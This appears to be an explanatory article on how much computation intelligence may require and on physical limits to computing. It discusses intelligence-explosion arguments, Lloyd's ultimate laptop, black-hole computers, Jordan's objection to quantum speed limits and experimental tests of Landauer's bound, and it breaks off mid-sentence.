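# How much computation intelligence needs, and the physical limits on it

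## The question and the quantities it turns on

Two linked questions in the study of artificial intelligence (AI) are how much computation intelligence needs and how much computation is physically possible. An ability such as proving theorems or running a company might take about as much computation as a human brain performs, far less, or as much as a "Jupiter brain", a hypothetical computer the size of a planet. Any computer takes up space, uses energy, gives off heat and sends signals no faster than light. From these facts, physicists can work out how much computation a given amount of matter could ever do.

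Both subjects bear on the claim that AI systems could soon improve themselves, or one another, until they far exceed human beings. The claim would lose much of its force if physics set a ceiling only a little above the human brain. It would lose as much if the abilities in question needed vastly more computation than anyone can build. Neither number means much alone, since what counts is the gap between them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) writes the condition as an inequality:

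C_req(x, t) ≤ C_phys(t)

Here C_req(x, t) is the computation that a capability x requires at time t, and C_phys(t) is the computation that the infrastructure of that time can support. Software that fails the condition may exist as a design, but nobody can use it. According to the paper, the condition may fail long before computation reaches any fundamental limit, because power, cooling, networking and data centres grow only as fast as people can build them.

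Opinions about the size of the gap differ widely. In his December 2025 blog post *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers criticizes forecasts of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) for neglecting what he calls the physical reality of computation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the upper bound on the efficiency of AI algorithms very far above the present level, and probably far above that of the human brain too. The two positions conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Dettmers is writing about limits on hardware, while the other work is about possible improvements in software. A high upper bound would also only allow rapid progress, not show that it will happen.

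### Where the two ideas come from

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and finds the idea of runaway improvement in a 1959 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good. The version people still cite is Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

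Good states the argument without quantities and does not say where the explosion would stop, but elsewhere in the paper he guesses at costs. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that nobody needs a machine with a man's intelligence, because there is an easier and more usual way to make human brains. Good agreed that a machine with only human-level intelligence would be uneconomic, but thought it "fairly probable" that an ultraintelligent one could be built for twice the money. His guess implies that the step in requirements from human to superhuman intelligence is small, but he gives no calculation to support this.

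He also estimated roughly that, at ten dollars for each artificial neuron, simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars. But he doubted that a machine would have to match the brain. Neurons are unreliable, so the brain must use part of its activity for redundancy, and a computer with reliable parts might need far fewer operations per second. Sixty years later, that doubt still applies to every attempt to use the brain as a measure of what intelligence requires. Good was wrong about the timing. In a passage quoted in Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity*, he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would appear within the twentieth century.

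Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, used the term "Jupiter brain" for a computing system "on the planetary scale or beyond" and asked how physics would limit one. In a footnote, he says the term probably came from Perry Metzger, a member of the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts for radical technology swapped ideas in the 1990s. Bradbury (2004), in *A minor point on the history of Matrioshka Brains*, also names Metzger as the most probable source. The evidence is thin because the early messages went to a private list. A few months before his paper, Sandberg had traced the idea to Keith Henson, who had talked of turning Jupiter's mass into computers to run copies of himself, but Bradbury replied that Henson did not claim the idea as his own.

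A comment on the blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* explains that a Jupiter brain is just a gigantic computer. Despite the name, it may be nowhere near Jupiter's size and nothing like a brain. It might house one enormous mind, a society of minds, or none.

### Units

Comparing a brain, a data centre and a planet takes only a handful of units. The sizes in the table are round figures.

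| Quantity | Meaning | A familiar size |
|---|---|---|
| Order of magnitude | A factor of ten | An airliner flies about two orders of magnitude faster than a person walks |
| Bit | One choice between two values, 0 or 1 | A letter of plain English text usually takes 8 bits |
| FLOP | One arithmetic operation on two numbers | Multiplying two long numbers, a few minutes' work with pencil and paper |
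| FLOP/s | Such operations per second | The graphics processor of a recent phone manages about 10^12 |
| Joule | Unit of energy | Lifting an apple by one metre |
| Watt | One joule per second | A human brain runs on about 20 watts |
| Training compute | All the operations spent on producing a model | 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk |
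| Inference compute | The operations spent on running the finished model | About 10^14 FLOP for a page of text from a model with 100 billion parameters |

The notation 10^12 means a 1 followed by twelve zeros. People often confuse watts, which measure the rate of energy use, with joules, which measure an amount of energy, just as they confuse FLOP/s with FLOP. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 1.7 million joules a day, or roughly half a kilowatt-hour.

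The two entries on models differ by eleven orders of magnitude. A phone sustaining 10^12 FLOP/s would need about 300,000 years to perform the 10^25 FLOP of training, but only about two minutes to produce the page of text. The figure for the page uses the rule of thumb that a language model performs about two operations per parameter for each word or piece of a word it produces. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets.) Developers pay for training once, but they pay for inference every time someone uses the model.

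Forecasters therefore count training and inference compute separately. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a decade in which AI improves its own software and effective training compute (computation weighted by how well the software uses it) rises a trillionfold, or twelve orders of magnitude. Inference compute would grow by another four orders of magnitude, used to run more copies of the models or run them for longer, for a combined increase of sixteen orders of magnitude.

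### What it means for an ability to need computation

"This ability needs a lot of computation" can mean that learning it takes a lot of computation, that using it does, or that finding one particular answer takes a long search. These amounts can differ greatly, even within arithmetic. A child takes years to learn multiplication but can then multiply two four-digit numbers in a minute or so. If someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and reveals only the product, no ordinary computer using the best published methods can recover the primes in any useful time, although a laptop could check a proposed answer in an instant.

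If learning an ability takes a lot of computation, the first system to have that ability arrives later. After that, the computation needed for learning matters much less, because anyone who has the trained model's file can copy it. People can't copy skills this way, so every new doctor has to go through medical school. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts language models at very roughly 100,000 times less efficient than people as learners, comparing the computation used to train them with the computation a brain performs by adulthood. The figure is no more reliable than the estimate it uses of how much a brain computes, which is often put near 10^15 FLOP/s. If it is right, it suggests that human-level learning takes machines a great deal of computation, but also that a much more efficient way of learning exists, since brains use one.

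Every copy of a mind needs computation to use its abilities for as long as it runs. The amount needed determines how many such minds a given stock of chips can run and how fast each thinks. If using an ability required a planet-sized machine, better training would help only if it produced a smaller model.

The amount of computation a search needs depends more on the problem than on the searcher's intelligence. A 128-bit secret key, of the sort that protects bank transfers, has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine that tried 10^18 of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. A more intelligent attacker may avoid the search, for instance by stealing the key or finding a flaw in the cipher. If neither is possible, a very intelligent attacker can do no better than a dull one with equal hardware.

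These quantities can also substitute for one another. A chess program that evaluates positions poorly can make up for it by examining more moves. A figure for the computation chess needs therefore means little unless we know which program it describes, how well that program plays, and whether the figure includes training.

### Limits of physics, of technology and of the problem

The supply side needs similar care, because people use "limit" for things of very different firmness.

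Some limits follow from physical law and hold for any machine. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses three of them to derive ceilings for self-improving AI: Landauer's bound on the least heat that erasing a bit can release, Bekenstein's on the information that a region of given size and energy can hold, and Bremermann's on the rate at which a given amount of energy can compute. The speed of light is another such limit. Bounds like these apply per joule or per kilogram, so the total computation possible also depends on how much energy and matter are available. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that the solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and that expansion beyond it would be slow, with accessible resources growing only as the cube of time. If some kinds of intelligence need a galaxy's worth of resources, they are a very long way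 off even with perfect hardware and algorithms.

The limits of a particular technology are less fixed than those set by physics. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and another kind of hardware might do better. Power supply is also a limit of this kind. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* subtracts conversion and cooling losses from a data centre's electricity before applying Landauer's bound to the rest, and engineers can reduce those losses, given time and money. But such limits can still be the ones that constrain progress, so the remote physical bounds alone are little guide to the next ten years.

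The problem itself can set the limit, whatever the hardware. Sandberg calls such limits "software limits" and distinguishes them from physical limits. His examples include the complexity of problems, the fundamental limits of Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) and the difficulty of acquiring information. The philosophical literature already contains one dispute over software limits. The computer scientist Drew McDermott in effect required a self-improving program to solve ever larger cases of an NP-complete problem quickly. NP-complete problems include many scheduling and routing puzzles. A solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one, and most experts doubt that any exists. Muehlhauser (2012) shared this doubt but denied that it mattered, because an intelligence explosion requires only that machines vastly outperform people,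 who have no fast general method either. The reply is sound, but it only removes one supposed proof that an explosion is impossible. It leaves open how many of the tasks that people care about are hard in this way.

Many arguments are loose because they confuse these limits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that an intelligence explosion might stop well below the limits of intelligence itself, for example at the limit of a kind of chip, and that two explosions need not end at the same level. Writers sometimes assume instead that an explosion, once begun, would continue to the limits of intelligence, and they then describe the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational.

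### Computation as a stand-in for intelligence

These quantities all measure computation, but intelligence has no agreed unit. An IQ score places a person relative to other people, so "twice the IQ" has no clear meaning, and the scale offers no way to score a machine far outside the human range. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) defines a quantity χ and claims that it makes intelligence a measurable physical property, subject to limits like those on a heat engine. Researchers have not adopted χ as a common measure.

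In practice, people measure computation by counting operations. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of computer hardware as part of a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century. He rightly treated software as a further problem, since a machine that matches the brain's FLOP/s still needs a suitable program to be intelligent.

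How well computation serves as a proxy depends on what "more intelligent" means. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, which the reading-group post *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together and does best on work that splits into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do tasks that other animals cannot. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Collective superintelligence*, by Leo and Pablo, counts a system as the collective kind only if it vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains, a threshold that a large company does not meet.

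The speed and number of minds convert fairly directly into computation. Twice the FLOP/s can run the same mind up to twice as fast, or run two copies of it. The post gives Bostrom's estimate that digital components work ten million times faster than neurons. A mind sped up by that full factor would do a year of thinking in about three seconds. However, a computer with fewer working parts than the brain would gain less than this, because it has to use each part many times to do the same job.

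Even these conversions depend on the task. The post gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one would. Quality of thought is even harder to relate to computation. The post notes that it is not obvious what multiplying quality by a given factor would mean, and no formula converts FLOP into quality. Whether more computation yields better thinking has to be tested by experiment, and most of the evidence comes from AI systems trained at very different scales.

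## The greatest possible speed and memory of a piece of matter

A computer works by changing from one state to another. If a piece of matter can pass through only a limited number of different states in a second, it seems that no computer made from it can take more steps than that in a second. Physicists have used this idea to calculate the maximum computing speed of any object from its energy, and a similar idea gives its maximum memory.

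### Speed and energy

In quantum mechanics, two states count as different only if some measurement can tell them apart with certainty. Physicists call such states orthogonal. Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that getting from any state to an orthogonal one takes at least the time

t ≥ πħ/(2E)

Here E is the system's average energy above the lowest energy it can have, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds.

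The proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of energy levels E_n, each with a share p_n, and the shares add up to one. As time passes, each component turns like the hand of a clock, at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state at time t and the state at the start is

S(t) = Σ p_n e^(−iE_n t/ħ)

The overlap is 1 at the start, when all the hands point the same way, and falls to 0 when the state becomes orthogonal to the original. Margolus and Levitin used the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds whenever x is zero or more. Setting x = E_n t/ħ for each level and adding up the levels gives

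Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ) + (2/π) Im S

where Re S and Im S are the real and imaginary parts of the overlap. Both parts are zero when S is zero. That leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ), so t cannot be less than πħ/(2E).

A system can therefore change to a distinguishable state at most 2E/(πħ) times a second. A system divided equally between its lowest level and a level of energy 2E reaches this rate, but it only flips back and forth between the same two states. In a long cycle of mutually distinguishable states, the maximum is half that, about 3 × 10^33 changes per second for each joule. The factor of two hardly matters at this scale, and later writers mostly use the higher figure.

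An earlier limit of this form depended on the spread of a system's energy. The spread can be as large as you like even when the average energy is small, so that limit set no maximum speed for a given average energy.

Hans Bremermann had proposed such a maximum in 1962. In its usual modern form, his limit is mc²/h, where h is 2πħ. For a kilogram of matter, this is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second, a quarter of what the Margolus-Levitin theorem gives. The two figures are close, but that isn't strong evidence for his reasoning, because almost any argument that divides an energy by Planck's constant will produce a number of about this size. Bremermann was asking how much energy it takes to communicate a bit, not how fast a system can change. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) also notes criticisms that he misread the uncertainty principle for energy and time. Sandberg opens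 his discussion of speed by quoting the physicist Rolf Landauer, who mocked people for writing E = h/t on a napkin over lunch and taking it for a law.

### One kilogram in one litre

Lloyd applied the theorem to what he called the "ultimate laptop", a kilogram of matter occupying one litre. By E = mc², a kilogram contains about 9 × 10^16 joules. If all that energy went into computing, the laptop could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. These are elementary operations such as flipping a bit. Multiplying two long numbers takes thousands of them, so the figure in FLOP/s would be a few orders of magnitude lower.

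Dividing the work among more processors would not raise the total speed. If a million logic gates share the energy equally, each runs at a millionth of the speed one gate could reach with all the energy.

The laptop's memory depends on how many different states the matter can be in. A row of eight switches has 2^8 possible settings and stores eight bits, and in general a system with W possible states stores log₂ W bits. Thermodynamic entropy, S = k ln W, counts the same states in different units (k is Boltzmann's constant), so the number of bits is

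I = S/(k ln 2)

The entropy in this formula is the maximum the matter could have. It depends only on how many arrangements are available, so the computer doesn't have to be disordered. A pack of cards, for example, has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders. A shuffled pack could be in any of them, but someone who arranges the pack deliberately can use the same orders to send a 225-bit message. Lloyd likewise assumes that the working laptop is always in one exactly known state, so its actual entropy is zero.

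To find the maximum memory, Lloyd supposed that the whole kilogram turns into radiation filling the litre. The radiation has a temperature of 5.9 × 10^8 kelvin and an entropy equivalent to 2.1 × 10^31 bits. He compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion. The estimate depends little on unknown particle physics, since ten thousand times as many kinds of light particle would increase the memory only tenfold. With all of its memory in use, the laptop could flip each bit about 10^19 times a second.

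Lloyd doesn't suggest that anyone could build this laptop. The calculation assumes complete control over matter at the temperature of a nuclear explosion. The laptop would also have to discard its errors, which releases heat. He estimates that it would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in 10^10 operations. Even at that rate, 4 × 10^26 watts would have to flow through it, about the total output of the Sun.

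The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, allows far more memory. It limits the information in any region of radius R that contains energy E:

I ≤ 2πER/(ħc ln 2)

For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the Bekenstein bound is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits, nearly eleven orders of magnitude above Lloyd's estimate. The bound is proportional to ER/(ħc), which is about 10^41 for this sphere, while the entropy of radiation grows only as the three-quarter power of that quantity. This difference in exponents accounts for a factor of about 10^10.

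Sandberg's examples show that the Bekenstein bound is very loose for ordinary objects. It would allow a single hydrogen atom to hold four million bits. He considers Lloyd's radiation formula a much tighter limit in practice.

### Black holes

A black hole does reach the Bekenstein bound. Lloyd considered crushing the laptop until it became one, with a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres. Its energy would be the same, so its maximum speed would still be 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. But the bound is proportional to the radius, so the memory would shrink to 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or about five petabytes, which is less than a present-day data centre holds.

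Crushing the laptop into a black hole would also shorten the time signals take to cross it, relative to the time a bit takes to flip. Light needs about a third of a nanosecond to cross the one-litre version, and in that time each bit can flip about ten billion times. Distant parts therefore have to do most of their work independently, which suits a task that splits into many separate pieces. In the black hole, a signal can travel around to the far side in about a fifth of the time a bit takes to flip, so every bit can affect every other within a single step. The machine can therefore work serially, with each step using results of the previous step from anywhere in the memory.

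Black holes lose energy through Hawking radiation, and Lloyd estimated that a one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after at most 10^32 operations. A black hole's lifetime grows as the cube of its mass, so one as heavy as the Sun would take about 2 × 10^67 years to evaporate.

Any answer to the computation would have to come out in the black hole's radiation. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, give reasons to doubt that anyone could use it. For about the first half of the hole's life, the radiation is completely random. After that, someone could in principle recover the result, but they would have to measure all of the radiation emitted so far and might need full knowledge of the hole's internal dynamics. Some researchers suspect that a black hole scrambles information so thoroughly that reading it would be like breaking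 a code.

Errors are another obstacle, because a black hole performs far more operations in its lifetime than it has bits to record its mistakes. A one-kilogram hole would need an error rate below about one in 10^15 operations, and heavier holes would need even lower rates. Reilly and Lloyd conclude that error correction appears physically intractable even for very small holes.

Gravity may also lower the maximum speed. Gambini, Porto and Pullin (2005) argue this in *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, based on the limits gravity places on measuring time. For the one-litre laptop, they get limits three orders of magnitude below Lloyd's for parallel computation and nine orders below for serial computation. For a one-kilogram black hole, they get about 10^47 operations per second. These results depend on untested ideas about quantum gravity.

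Relativity might offer another way round the limits by giving the computer more time. A traveller who accelerates close to the speed of light ages less than a computer that stays behind, so a calculation that takes the computer centuries might take only a year of the traveller's life. In some spacetimes that general relativity permits, the computer appears to get infinite time. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, find that quantum effects prevent this. An accelerating traveller feels heat, and one who can survive a temperature T gains at most a factor of e^(πkTτ/ħ) during a time τ on the traveller's own clock. Borsten and Kim see the Bekenstein bound as the counterpart of this limit for memory rather than running time.

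The limit rules out infinite gains but very little else. At room temperature, the exponent increases by about 10^14 every second. The traveller would have to accelerate at nearly 10^22 times the Earth's gravity to feel even room temperature.

### Jordan's objection

The Margolus-Levitin theorem limits how quickly a system can reach an orthogonal state. Lloyd's speed limit on computing also assumes that every operation takes the machine to an orthogonal state, which the theorem does not prove. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) showed that a quantum computer's operations need not do this.

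His design has one set of quantum bits (qubits) for the data and another that acts as a clock, recording how many of the program's G operations the machine has completed. Moving the clock forward one place carries out the next operation, and moving it back undoes the last one. The computation therefore behaves like a particle moving along a line whose points are the stages of the program.

A quantum particle can be spread out as a wave, and Jordan makes this wave about as long as the whole program. He adds G idle steps before the program, so the wave begins where no work has been done, and G more after it, so the wave ends where all the work is complete. Along the way, the wave passes through only about three orthogonal states, however many operations the program has. The number of operations per second per unit of energy grows in proportion to G and has no upper limit.

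Such a blurred computation still carries out its steps in the right order, even though the timing of each one is very uncertain, because the uncertainties are linked. Similarly, someone who has no idea when a train will pass still knows that the second carriage will come after the first. The wave broadens as it travels, so the final measurement may find the program unfinished. In Jordan's worked example, with 2G idle steps at each end, this measurement gives the finished result at least 88% of the time.

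The objection is narrower in practice than the paper's title suggests. If the forces between the qubits have a fixed strength, a longer program needs less energy but runs at the same speed or slower. To get ever higher speeds from a fixed amount of energy, Jordan has to make the forces stronger as the program gets longer. He leaves open whether any design could avoid this, and whether the scheme could tolerate noise and imperfect parts. In the simplest version, the clock also needs about one qubit for every operation, so a long program would require a huge machine.

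Other work supports Jordan's conclusion that energy alone does not determine computing speed. According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* (2026), a quantum computer that searches by slowly changing the forces on its qubits moves to a nearly orthogonal state only once, so the theorem sets no strict minimum on the energy it needs. *Closed systems refuting quantum-speed-limit hypotheses* (2023) shows that the theorem does not extend in any obvious way to systems whose forces change over time, although including the energy of whatever changes the forces could restore it. The review article *Quantum speed limits* (2017) reports Jordan's conclusion without disputing it.

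The closest thing to a reply comes from Cottrell and Montero, who narrow the scope of Lloyd's claim. In *Complexity Is Simple!* (2017), they point out that Lloyd was considering the logic operations of classical computers. A classical computer holds a definite pattern of 0s and 1s at each step, and any two different patterns are orthogonal, so Lloyd's limit holds for it. They say that no useful limit is known for quantum operations that change the state only slightly. In 2025, Reilly and Lloyd restated the original bound for both quantum and classical computers, without citing Jordan.

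So the energy limit still applies to any machine that works like today's computers. For quantum computers in general it needs extra assumptions, and Jordan himself thought it unlikely that the universe allows unlimited speed. He suggested combining a maximum density of qubits, ρ, with a maximum signal speed, v. An operation on two neighbouring qubits then takes at least about

t ≈ 1/(ρ^(1/3) v)

because a signal has to cross the gap between them. This limit does not mention energy at all.

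Even where the energy limit applies, a working computer may not be able to reach it. *Quantum Frequential Computing* (2024) notes that a useful computer needs much more structure than a system that simply runs through orthogonal states. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) proves that a system can never exactly reach the limit if it has a nonzero probability of being in each of its possible states, as anything in equilibrium with warm surroundings does.

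### Ordinary matter

The limits are much lower for a machine made of atoms and molecules. Most of the energy in Lloyd's calculation is in the mass of the particles, and a computer that used it would no longer be made of atoms. The limits for a solid machine therefore depend on the energy of its chemical bonds.

Sandberg puts the maximum for molecular computers at about 10^15 changes of state per second. An operation that takes 10^-15 seconds involves an energy of about h/t, or 6.6 × 10^-19 joules. A strong chemical bond has an energy of about 6 × 10^-19 joules, so a molecule that switched much faster would begin to break up. Detailed designs are much slower. The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler has described a computer made of tiny sliding rods that would take about a nanosecond per switch, a million times longer. It is slower because a push travels along a rod only at the speed of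 sound.

Atoms also limit storage. Sandberg reports Drexler's proposal to store bits in long carbon molecules, where a hydrogen or fluorine atom at a given place marks a 0 or a 1. Allowing for packing and reading equipment, Drexler estimated about ten atoms per bit, or around 5 × 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre. DNA needs 32 atoms per bit. A litre of Drexler's memory would hold 5 × 10^24 bits, about one four-millionth of the ultimate laptop's capacity.

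Jordan's formula provides a check on these figures. At Drexler's density, neighbouring bits are about 0.6 nanometres apart, and light crosses that distance in 2 × 10^-18 seconds. Signalling between neighbours at that speed would allow about 5 × 10^17 operations per second, which is about five hundred times the rate chemical bonds can withstand, so the bonds are the tighter limit in molecular matter.

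Lloyd made a similar estimate for a kilogram of ordinary matter, which contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored one bit and took part in 10^15 operations per second, the total would be 10^40 operations per second. That is ten orders of magnitude below the ultimate laptop, because the energy of the chemical bonds in a kilogram is about ten orders of magnitude less than its mc². The energy limit is therefore quite informative if we count only the energy used for computing. In some early quantum computers, single nuclei flip as fast as the theorem allows for the energy of their interaction with a magnetic field.

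Denser matter could store more information. Sandberg suggests that the material of white dwarf stars might hold 10^29 bits per cubic centimetre, with two kinds of carbon nucleus encoding the bits, but he is less sure that it could compute. A litre of it would weigh up to a thousand tonnes, and only something like a star's gravity would keep it from flying apart.

The ultimate bounds therefore put almost no constraint on any machine that people could build. If one FLOP takes ten thousand elementary operations, a kilogram of ordinary matter working at Lloyd's 10^40 operations per second would still perform 10^36 FLOP/s, or 10^21 times the usual estimate for a human brain. Other obstacles, such as data transfer and heat, would stop its designers long before they reached that speed. At 10^12 bits per second, reading a memory of 10^23 bits would take thousands of years. Heat is a worse obstacle,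 because if each of the 10^40 operations per second erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off at least 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a million times the power that humanity now uses.

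## Heat: the energy cost of computing

The minimum heat released by erasing a bit is called Landauer's bound, after Rolf Landauer, who proposed it in 1961 while working at IBM. Erasing a bit means resetting it so that nobody can recover its earlier value. The bound holds for any kind of memory, from a transistor to a molecule, and it limits how much computing an ordinary machine can do with a joule.

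### Where the bound comes from

Suppose a memory holds one bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It has two possible states, so by the formula S = k ln W its entropy is k ln 2. Resetting the memory to 0, whatever it held before, leaves only one possible state. The entropy is then k ln 1, which is zero, so it has fallen by k ln 2.

By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain an entropy of Q/T when they absorb an amount of heat Q. Therefore

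Q ≥ kT ln 2

Erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin, about room temperature, and 2.9 × 10^-23 joules at 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space. Running a computer at the lower temperature saves energy only if its surroundings are also cold, because even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 kelvin to 300.

Resetting a bit requires a minimum amount of energy because the same procedure must work for both starting values. If the machine had a second copy of the bit, it could use the copy to choose between leaving the bit alone and flipping it, neither of which has a minimum energy. Most of the logic gates in an ordinary chip lose information in the same way as a reset. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. It outputs 0 for the other three combinations, so a 0 isn't enough to work out what the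 inputs were. With random inputs, the gate loses an average of about 1.2 bits per operation.

### Testing it with a bead

The first direct test came in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in full. The memory was a silica bead, two micrometres across, in water. A laser beam switched ten thousand times a second between two points about a micrometre apart, so the bead behaved as if it sat in one of two neighbouring dips with a barrier between them. The left dip stood for 0 and the right for 1.

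To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser, which lowered the barrier from more than 8 kT to about 2.2 kT. They then moved the water past the laser at a steadily increasing speed, so that the drag pushed the bead to the left. Then they raised the barrier again. They followed the same steps whichever side the bead started on.

The heat was too small for any thermometer to detect, so the experimenters filmed the bead at about 500 frames a second and calculated the heat from the force on it and the distance it moved. The average heat fell as they lengthened the erasure from 5 to 40 seconds. Extrapolating to an infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT, compared with the predicted minimum of 0.69 kT. Some single runs released less than this minimum because jostling water molecules happened to carry the bead the right way, but the minimum applies only to the average.

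This test had weaknesses. The bead ended on the correct side in at most about 95% of the runs, and the average included only those runs. The heat from lowering and raising the barrier had to come from simulations, which put it at about a tenth of the bound.

In *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) achieved complete erasure. They tracked a smaller particle with a camera and pushed it with electric forces that a computer updated every 10 milliseconds, which let them keep a barrier of 13 kT. Erasing a bit took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work. In a control, they raised and lowered the barrier in the same way but didn't push the particle to one side. The particle could end up in either dip, so the procedure erased nothing, and it took only 0.05 kT. The control is the best evidence that the erasure itself requires the work, which some physicists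 and philosophers had disputed.

### Erasing quickly and reliably

Both experiments were extremely slow by the standards of a computer. Erasing faster costs more, mainly because of friction. To drag a bead through water in half the time takes twice the force over the same distance, so the extra work is inversely proportional to the time allowed. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated how small the extra work can be if the experimenter has full control of the forces. The least work W for a complete erasure in time τ satisfies

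ln 2 + V/(2Dτ) ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + 2V/(Dτ)

Here V is the variance of the particle's position before the erasure, and D measures how quickly the particle diffuses. V/D is roughly the time the particle takes to diffuse from one side to the other, and an erasure in a tenth of that time takes between 6 and 21 kT. The fast method that uses the least energy pushes the particle only just over the border, which halves the distance and so cuts the extra work to a quarter. Earlier experiments had used three to six times as much extra work as necessary.

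In *Experimentally achieving minimal dissipation via thermodynamically optimal transport*, Oikawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) reached the theoretical minimum using a laser that could produce almost any pattern of forces, and confirmed the trade-off between speed, heat and accuracy. Engineers rarely have such fine control. *Fast-erasure energy-cost lower bound and its first-order correction under restricted control* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if they can only tilt the memory and change the height of its barrier, a fast and nearly perfect erasure takes twice as much extra work as it would with full control.

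When a memory has almost no friction, the heat from a fast erasure stays in it. *Adiabatic computing for optimal thermodynamic efficiency of information processing* (2023) reports that in the extreme case the memory's temperature doubles and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit rises from 0.69 kT to kT. A second fast erasure then starts with a warm memory. *Reliability and operation cost of underdamped memories during cyclic erasures* (2023) reports experiments on repeated erasure in which, above a certain speed, the temperature rose sharply and the memory stopped being reliable.

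None of this carries over simply to chips. Electrons cross a transistor far faster than a bead crosses a micrometre of water, so "fast" means a much shorter time there. Slowing an operation down may not reduce its heat. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) notes that in real memory cells, heat increases in proportion to the time an operation takes. This is probably because current leaks through the cell for as long as it is switched on.

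Reliability adds surprisingly little to the bound itself. If an erasure succeeds with probability p, the minimum heat is

kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

which is 0.19 kT for p = 0.8, 0.64 kT for p = 0.99 and 0.69 kT for p = 1. Keeping the bit safe afterwards is more demanding. The chance that thermal noise will carry a bit over a barrier of height E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), so a chance of one in 10^20 needs a barrier of about 46 kT. A machine could in principle recover the energy it spends on raising such barriers. Ordinary chips turn it into heat at every switch, and in 2014 Jun and colleagues put the lowest switching energies at around 1,000 kT.

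### From erasures to arithmetic

At room temperature, a joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10^20 bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, uses this limit to estimate the maximum number of operations per joule. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and outputs 8, so it erases 8. Allowing for intermediate steps raises this to 10. The maximum is then about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude above today's level of about 10^13.

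Forethought doesn't state the precision behind the figure for today, 10^13 operations per joule, and arithmetic on shorter numbers takes less energy. Nvidia's specifications for its B200 chip imply about 4.5 × 10^12 operations per joule with 8-bit numbers and 9 × 10^12 with 4-bit numbers. So 10^13 looks like a figure for 4-bit arithmetic, or for 8-bit arithmetic if the count includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. With plain 8-bit arithmetic on that chip, the gap would be 6.8 orders of magnitude, hardly different from the gap at 10^13.

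The allowance for intermediate steps matters much more. A standard circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has several hundred logic gates. If each gate erases about one bit, the maximum falls to around 10^18 FLOP per joule. If each gate also dissipates the 46 kT that keeps its signal reliable, the maximum is around 2 × 10^16, only about three orders of magnitude above today's chips. A machine could gain the full 6.5 orders only by doing nearly all its intermediate steps without erasing anything, which would make it close to a reversible computer.

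### Computing without erasing

Landauer's bound doesn't apply to a machine that never erases a bit. But computers produce vast amounts of intermediate data, and a machine that kept it all would soon run out of memory. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed how to get rid of the data without erasing it. Works in Progress likens his method to a hiker who goes back along the trail and removes every trace of the walk. It has three stages:

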